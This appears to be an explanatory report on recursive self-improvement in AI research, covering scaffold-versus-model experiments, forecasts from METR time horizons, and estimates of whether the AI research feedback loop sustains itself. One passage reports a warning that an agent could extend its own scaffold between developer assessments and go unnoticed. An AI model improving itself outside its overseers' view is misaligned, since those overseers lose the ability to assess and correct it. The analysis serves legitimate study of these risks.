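| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 93.6 | 9.2 | 59 |
| *TTHE* | MiMo V2.5 | 32.0 | 56.0 | 24.0 | 35 |
| *TTHE* | GPT-5.5 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 32.0 | 50 |

The scaffold removed similar shares of Qwen's and Gemini's failures. Qwen gained five times as many points as Gemini, mainly because Gemini had so few failures to remove. But Gemini used the scaffold more fully, following the recipe for domain calculations in 94.2% of its runs, compared with 30.8% for Qwen.

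GPT-5.5 started slightly ahead of MiMo and gained more. But the scaffold had evolved on the same batch of questions, so part of each model's gain may not carry over to new questions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolved scaffold removed 13% of o3-mini's failures, 38% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex on six other models. All six improved, by 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) to 23.3 points (GLM-5). The paper suggests that GPT-4.1 gained little because a stronger or better-adjusted starting point leaves less room for improvement. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it may have been too weak to benefit much. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a method that helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more than the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and another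 study in which the strongest models gained less than mid-level ones. The invented example has the same pattern.

Gains from scaffolding therefore fade on a given benchmark partly because fewer failures remain to be fixed. If a laboratory moves on to problems that its new model mostly fails, $1-b$ is large again, and the gain depends on whether the scaffold helps with the new kind of failure. Frontier research has many such problems, so a fading gain on SWE-bench is weak evidence that scaffolding will stop mattering in frontier research.

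It also means that any fixed conversion rate between scaffolding and model training will soon be out of date. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed one such rate, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would raise a score as much as a given enhancement does. Their estimates were for models that are now several generations old.

### When the model designs the improvement process

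In most of these systems, people decide how the improvement process works, and the model only carries out the steps. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, tested letting the model decide. One model, the optimizer, improves written instructions that another, the target, uses to solve tasks. The goal, budget and final test stay fixed. In their open-ended method, the optimizer chooses what evidence to collect, what to rewrite and when to stop. They compared it with SkillOpt, which prescribes all of these steps.

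The target in the following comparison was always the small model Qwen3.5-4B. With the original instructions, it solved 30.6% of the LiveMath problems and answered 66.9% of the SearchQA questions correctly.

| Optimizer | LiveMath, open-ended (%) | LiveMath, SkillOpt (%) | SearchQA, open-ended (%) | SearchQA, SkillOpt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 |
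| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The medium model did better with the prescribed steps, and GPT-5.5 did better without them. The weak model could not issue a valid command in the open-ended method, although it raised its own LiveMath score by 25 points with SkillOpt. Its failure is weak evidence about whether it had useful ideas, and a more forgiving interface might have let it continue.

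How much a stronger optimizer seemed to matter also depended on the method. Replacing the medium optimizer with GPT-5.5 added 16.1 points on LiveMath in the open-ended method, but only 2.4 with SkillOpt. On SearchQA, it added 7.1 points in the open-ended method and 0.6 with SkillOpt. If researchers test successive models only in a rigid pipeline, they may conclude that self-improvement barely depends on the model, and be surprised by what the next model does with more freedom.

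The open-ended method gave GPT-5.5 a modest advantage in this comparison, amounting to five problems out of 124 on LiveMath. Across eight combinations of benchmark and target, however, it beat SkillOpt seven times and tied once, typically using about a third of the budget for running the target. GPT-5.5 also needed the feedback from those runs. When it rewrote the instructions once without running the target, the LiveMath scores fell.

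Xue and Yang also used GPT-5.5 as the target. When GPT-5.5 was the optimizer for both targets, GPT-5.5 gained more than Qwen on three of the four benchmarks. The largest difference was on spreadsheet tasks, where GPT-5.5 gained 36.4 points and Qwen gained 3.6. Qwen gained slightly more on LiveMath. Better instructions can evidently help a stronger model more than a weaker one, even on a task where the stronger model already had the higher score.

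### Fixed and expanding sets of changes

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask how long an agent can keep improving its work while its model stays frozen. Let $V$ be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, $z_0$ the first draft, and $\eta_t$ the guaranteed average gain in round $t$. Quality can't exceed 1, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

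If the first draft scores 0.6 out of 1, all later rounds can add at most 0.4, so the gains must shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that revision levels off in this way as long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. Revision can avoid this only if that set keeps growing. For example, an agent may be stuck because a test fails at random and it can't tell whether its fixes work. If it writes a small script that isolates the fault, it can check those fixes and reuse the script in every later round.

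To apply this to AI, they make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the network stays the same.
- Each network $W$ has a maximum quality $V^*(W)$ that no scaffold it can build will exceed.

This maximum is much like the capability $C$ defined earlier, the best result a model could reach with any scaffold. If both assumptions hold, the progress of an agent with a frozen model must eventually level off, but it could speed up or jump before then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that developers mostly reassess a system after further training, so they could miss an agent that extends its own scaffold between assessments.

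They proved the mathematical steps and checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They did not prove either assumption and have no direct way to measure the set of reachable changes.

The proof also gives only limited support for escape. It shows that if every round adds at least some fixed gain, the total will eventually pass any limit. On a benchmark with a top score of 100%, scores can't keep rising by a fixed amount, so an expanding scaffold can only postpone the levelling off. Unlimited improvement would need a measure of quality with no maximum and, under the second assumption, changes to the network as well.

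Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best answer from several agents can't raise the ceiling above that of the best single agent, where the ceiling is the highest quality an agent reaches on any task. This doesn't limit the share of tasks the agents can solve together. If one agent solves only task A and another solves only task B, a judge that recognises the right answers can get both.

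The experiments are consistent with gains levelling off, but they don't identify the cause. Two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, each had up to four rounds to fix 55 software faults. Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.029 in the third. But the agents stopped once they had solved a task, so each later round had fewer and harder tasks. The amount of changed code also shrank over time in 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, but it shrank in much the same way in 9,395 sessions of human programming from before AI tools.

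The comparison within the Darwin Gödel Machine fits the hypothesis better. Gains soon levelled off when the original agent did all the editing, but lasted longer when the editor could improve. However, the full system ran for only 80 rounds, too few to tell whether its gains would also have levelled off a little later.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also varied the prompt. The agent began each new round with no information about its last attempt, with only its previous changes, or with those changes and a list of the tests that still failed. Counting only fixes that passed every test, Sonnet fixed 71% to 75% of the faults and Haiku 29% to 38%, depending on the prompt. The choice of model clearly mattered, but the experiment detected no effect of the prompt. This is weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.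 Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need seven to nine times as many tasks.

They propose, but have not run, an experiment to test their first assumption. One frozen model would work with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with code search as well, and finally with the ability to write and keep new tools. If each step let the model solve tasks it could not solve before in any number of tries, the set of changes it could reach would have grown. But the experiment could not predict how much the same tools would help the model's successor, because it would test only one model.

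### Two models and two scaffolds

The smallest experiment that can separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold tests an old and a new model, each in both an old and a new scaffold. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old scaffold (%) | New scaffold (%) | Gain from scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Gain from model (points) | 20 | 10 | |

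A developer that replaced both at once would see a rise from 20% to 60% and could not say where the 40 points came from. Even with all four results, there is no single correct split. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for 30 points and the model for 10. If the model changes first, each accounts for 20. The split depends on the order because the scaffold helps the two models by different amounts. The difference is the interaction:

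$$I = (60 - 40) - (50 - 20) = -10$$

The interaction is positive when the scaffold adds more points to the new model than to the old one, and negative when it adds fewer. For the two Claude models in the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is $40.5 - 30.0 = +10.5$. For Qwen and Gemini in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, it is $9.2 - 48.8 = -39.6$.

Measuring an interaction takes many tasks, because the estimate combines the random errors of four results. With 200 separate tasks for each combination, the invented $-10$ would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 700 tasks per combination. Using the same tasks for all four combinations would usually reduce that number.

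Each combination of model and scaffold should have the same budget per task, because otherwise the new scaffold may score higher only through more attempts. The tasks should differ from those used to evolve the scaffold. They should also be hard enough that a better scaffold can still improve the new model's score. If that score is already near the maximum, the scaffold can add little, which forces the interaction between model and scaffold to be negative.

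The most useful version for studying recursive self-improvement would have each model write one of the scaffolds, starting from the same code and with the same budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model scores 40% in its own scaffold and 50% in the new model's, while the new model scores 55% in the old model's scaffold and 70% in its own. The new model would then be better both at using scaffolds and at writing them, since its scaffold raises the old model's score too. If each model instead did best in the scaffold it had written, the new model might just be writing software that suits itself.

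## Have results from earlier models predicted later ones?

Every claim about a future model is an extrapolation, and we can now check many past forecasts made from earlier language models. They have been most accurate when they extended a trend on a single test, although they often got its speed wrong, and less accurate when they used one test to predict another. We have hardly any record of forecasts from one kind of work to another.

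### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called the ability to do these tasks emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic with short numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters.

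Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If only a perfect answer counts and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are correct. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each token right scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

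The jump still matters when the whole answer has to be right, as with a change to training code, but a finer-grained score on the same task can give warning of it.

Two methods from 2024 tried to provide such warnings. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used benchmark results from about 100 public models. They summarised each model $m$ by a few capability scores, $S_m$, and assumed that

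$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $C_m$ is training compute and $E_m$ is the model's score on the task of interest. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all families. This method predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models, and GPT-4's results on agent tasks from scores on simpler benchmarks.

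Snell, Wallace and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models on the task itself, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than models that see only a few examples. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data to estimate the size at which models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. Compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, so the method could give about a year's warning in those cases.

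Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the pattern completely. The 2026 checkpoint experiments by Mao and colleagues support Snell's idea that training can reveal differences that a plain test misses, since two checkpoints with the same starting score had very different scores after training. The experiments also show that results depend heavily on the training data, which outsiders rarely know.

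### The time-horizon trend

METR introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

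METR originally found that $h$ doubled about every seven months. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six data points. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and published a new estimate. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at roughly three and a half months, which means $h$ grows about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

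We can check both rates against later models. The forecasts below start from the 40 minutes that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024).

| Model | Seven-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.5 hours | 3.3 hours | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.7 hours | 10.7 hours | About 12 hours |

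The slower trend underestimated Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 4.5. The faster trend did well, but it was estimated partly from GPT-5, so only Opus 4.6 is a real test of it.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. To locate $h$, testers need tasks that the model usually fails, and METR was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Lee quoted David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy", and concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been a statistical artefact. But even the bottom of the interval is nearly twice the seven-month forecast, so the old rate was almost certainly too slow.

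METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

If that second-hand report is right, two predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. That forecast still has a year to run. A preprint from the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's curve was an S-curve about to level off. FAI's *empiricists vs extrapolators* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same day. The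 later measurements count against an imminent plateau, though the release date alone does not.

So far, Cotra's first forecast looks too low and her revised one too high. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon is now about a working week, or 40 hours, which is at the top of her original range and well short of her revised guess. One more doubling before January would bring it to about 80 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact.

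The trend in time horizons may also be a poor measure of the trend in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models available at the time, so the ECI and the time horizon could both have shown the same false acceleration in 2024. It also points out that if ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. The time horizon is a test result, so forecasting it successfully doesn't establish how much more useful the model is.

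### Faster training code

The average speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test rose even faster, from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. Applying the seven-month doubling time to the Opus 4 result would have predicted a speed-up of about ninefold, less than a fifth of the actual figure.

This trend can't continue for long on the same code. A 52-fold speed-up leaves 1.9% of the original running time. Another 17-fold gain would cut that to about 0.1%, and at some point the hardware can't run the code any faster.

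The result also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. METR tried similar work on code that was already fast, from the nanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

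METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent speed-up, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then estimated the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

The newer models did better on both tests, but the size of the gain on one did not carry over to the other. Using Anthropic's series to predict how fast agents would improve a laboratory's already optimised code would have given an answer that was far off.

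### People's forecasts of AI research

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was about something closer to recursive self-improvement. He expected an acceleration factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR later estimated Anthropic's at 1.9 and attributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, which is two to five times the increase Greenblatt expected. This miss is less certain than those in the time horizon forecasts, because METR's estimate depends heavily on assumptions about task difficulty.

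*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted among other things that AI models would reach 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter put the best score that month at about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. By those figures, the score rose roughly half as much as predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project itself estimated that progress on quantitative measures was very roughly 65% of the forecast pace.

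Another commenter in the same thread looked at the horizon for 80% success. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, while the fastest curve from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. He thought this was strong evidence against the curve, since he expected no bigger release that year. But in Naam's charts, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of three to four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early.

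On research speed, the *AI 2027* scenario was, if anything, too slow. thezvi reads METR's doubling at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote in November that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A scenario can be too slow on one measure and too fast on another, so whether reality is "on track" depends on the measure.

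The answer also depends on which forecasts people remember. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes benchmarks on which AI caught up with people much faster than expected. His examples are good evidence that confident claims about what AI can't do have turned out wrong, but poor evidence of how often forecasts are too low, because he chose them for being surprising.

If forecasters were unbiased and typically off by a factor of two, about five of every 200 forecasts would be at least four times too low and about five at least four times too high. A collection of cases in which AI beat expectations would include only the five that were far too low.

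A fairer sample comes from asking the same people fixed questions in advance and grading everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a standing panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. So selection doesn't explain all the underestimates, at least for benchmarks.

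### From benchmarks to real research tasks

Benchmark trends have a worse record as forecasts of real work. In the spring of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 of their own tasks. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% more productive. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a useful warning because neither the models' coding scores nor the developers' impressions would have predicted the slowdown.

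More recently, in September 2026, the futurist and novelist Naam examined OpenAI's first chart of how its agents did on real research tasks from January to July. The agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that they could do tasks of up to about 15 minutes with 80% success, and noted that July's results were much like the average for the whole period. He took this to mean that the length of task they could do had not grown, while the lengths measured on benchmarks were rising fast.

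OpenAI had said that success rates "generally increased" across several task lengths during the same months. In its November report, it then reported that unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled between March and October, which seems to refute Naam.

The two measures are not directly comparable. Naam asked how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's later figures are success rates at a fixed task length, and the company had also updated its method since September. To see how both descriptions can be true, we can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges.

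| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. In the formula, $b$ falls from 1.0 to about 0.66, so the curve flattens as well as moving to the right. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. But Naam also got 16 minutes in November, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

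Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar split in METR's data. Opus 4.6 stood out at 50% success, but at 80% it lay on the straight line through OpenAI's earlier o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter thought noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. Another possibility is that agents are learning to complete long tasks some of the time faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. That would help a laboratory that can easily check results and rerun the failures much more than one where a person has to read every result.

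Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims for language models, makes a related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He calls 50% "a low bar" and notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%. If the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at such different rates, we can't use either to predict the horizon at 99%.

Naam's larger point still holds under OpenAI's new figures. He uses the rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At that rate, the 80% horizon should have grown nearly fourfold between March and October, but in the table it grew by about 30%.

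The gap in levels is large too. In September, Naam estimated that benchmarks implied an 80% horizon about 16 times longer than the one on OpenAI's real tasks. By November he put the ratio at 33, and at 41 for similar data from Google, whose agents had a horizon of about nine minutes. METR had expected a gap because it measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the codebase could be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

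Some of that could come from the choice of tasks, since OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate to agents. The results would understate the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have become better at picking tasks that agents do well.

### When the kind of work changes

Time horizons and code speed-ups are both measured on tasks that a program can check. Until recently, almost nobody had measured how well several generations of models choose a research direction or judge an argument, so there was little evidence about whether the same trends hold for that kind of work.

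METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are consistent with the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. A model with a week-long horizon could not necessarily do a week's worth of every kind of research work.

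These results come from a single round of tests, so they don't show how fast judgement is improving. Counting useful evaluations, of which there were none, could also hide gradual progress, as exact-match scores could in the dispute over emergence. The designs could get much better over several generations before METR's staff wanted to use one. Grading each design on a scale would reveal that progress earlier.

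The closest thing to a series comes from OpenAI's interviews about where the key ideas behind two of its models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers worked out ideas with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One researcher said the main idea for the newer model was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections of two models released about eleven weeks apart, which is too little to extrapolate from.

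## Does the feedback loop keep its strength as models improve?

One speed-up in AI research need not lead to another. If a laboratory doubles its research staff, progress gets faster, but it won't keep accelerating unless the laboratory keeps hiring, and it may slow down once researchers have used up the easiest ideas. An AI model that doubles everyone's output has the same effect, except that the extra progress also produces a better model. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before describes the present pace. To predict how that pace will change, we also need to know how much more research the better model makes possible and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find.

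### When progress speeds itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) reduce the problem to one number. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers, because the easy improvements are gone.

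The table shows one case in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one, and another in which it takes 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (growing by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

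If the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If the work grows by only half while the workforce doubles, each takes 25% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, but physical limits would stop the process well before that.

Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One doubling of software therefore multiplies cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. Because the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, the time $T$ that a doubling takes changes by

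$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, which makes this ratio less than 1, and slows if $r$ is below 1. In the table, $r$ is about 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Both cases start with the same two-month doubling, so someone who had measured only that doubling could not tell them apart. Fast progress also doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. If $r$ were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

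*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and there is no fixed level of AI capability at which this happens. If that is right, we would need to know how a developer uses its AI model, as well as how capable the model is, to tell whether the developer has passed the tipping point.

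### Estimates of $r$

People already do AI research, so we can estimate $r$ from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson calculated the last one in the table themselves, from a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm and growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

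| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and say that preliminary work by Epoch AI suggests $r$ is at least as high for language models. They then adjust their estimate upwards, because better scaffolds and fine-tuning might increase $r$ by up to a factor of two, as might new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4.

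The lower half of that range has more support than the upper half, which depends on these rough adjustments. Even the computer vision estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the tipping point. It also measures research effort by the number of published authors, which leaves out the yearly growth in researchers' computing power. If software efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers every twelve, $r$ is 1.5. But if computing power doubles every six months and counts for half of research effort, total effort also doubles every eight months, and $r$ falls to 1.

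Whatever $r$ is today, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson think this limit is far away. By their estimate, training the largest AI systems of early 2025 took about a hundred times as much computation as a human brain uses in growing up, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient learning. This suggests the loop could run for a long time, but we can't infer from it how quickly $r$ will decline.

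### How strong is the loop today?

Because AI does not yet do all the research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the feedback loop into separately measurable steps. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength.

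They build up from a standard economic model of innovation. Further versions add bottlenecks in labour, data and computing power, and a second loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. For their rough estimate they leave out revenue, which acts more slowly. With other inputs held fixed, progress then keeps accelerating if

$$r \times a \times b > 1$$

Here $a$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The other factor, $b$, is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

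Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental computing power had each been roughly tripling every year. They estimate $b$ at 6.5 from the relation between ECI scores and training compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if $a$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

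To estimate the real figure, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools did not clearly make engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of

$$1 \times \frac{\ln 4}{16} \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they point out that people's work is only one input to research. If that work had a weight of one half, a fourfold gain in people's productivity would only double research output, and the loop strength would fall to 0.28.

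Other inputs could raise the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If we use that figure and change nothing else, $r$ rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. So choosing a different published estimate of a single input can change the answer.

The 9% is also an average over many months, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose". They write that the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

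Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The method of Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar result with a lower estimate of productivity. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If models gained about 15 points in that year, the multiplier grew by only 3% per point and the loop strength is about 0.19. These workers may have misjudged their own productivity, but Anthropic's staff may have done so too.

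METR's November assessment changes one of these inputs. As The Indian Express reported, Anthropic's staff now put the productivity gain from the company's most capable internal model at about 12 times, triple the earlier estimate. For that gain to meet the 15% threshold, the model could score at most about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 already scores about that much higher, and the internal model is probably well ahead of Opus 4.8. If the internal model is 30 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is again about 9% per point. Once we allow for the better model, the new estimate gives little reason to think the loop has become stronger.

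The most recent step suggests the same. Staff had reported about half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is 10 points better, which is about four months' progress at the pace METR measured, the reported gain grew by about 7% per point. METR considers such polls very weak evidence, so this comparison can't show that the gain per point has stopped rising either.

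Cunningham and colleagues don't use the measured pace, 1.9 times the old one, in their calculation. It also doesn't contradict Naam's calculation, since a feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Much of Naam's wider case comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks, which an assessment of Anthropic doesn't change.

The AI labs have better data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs, how the labs split research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, but the company's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

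### The work that AI does not speed up

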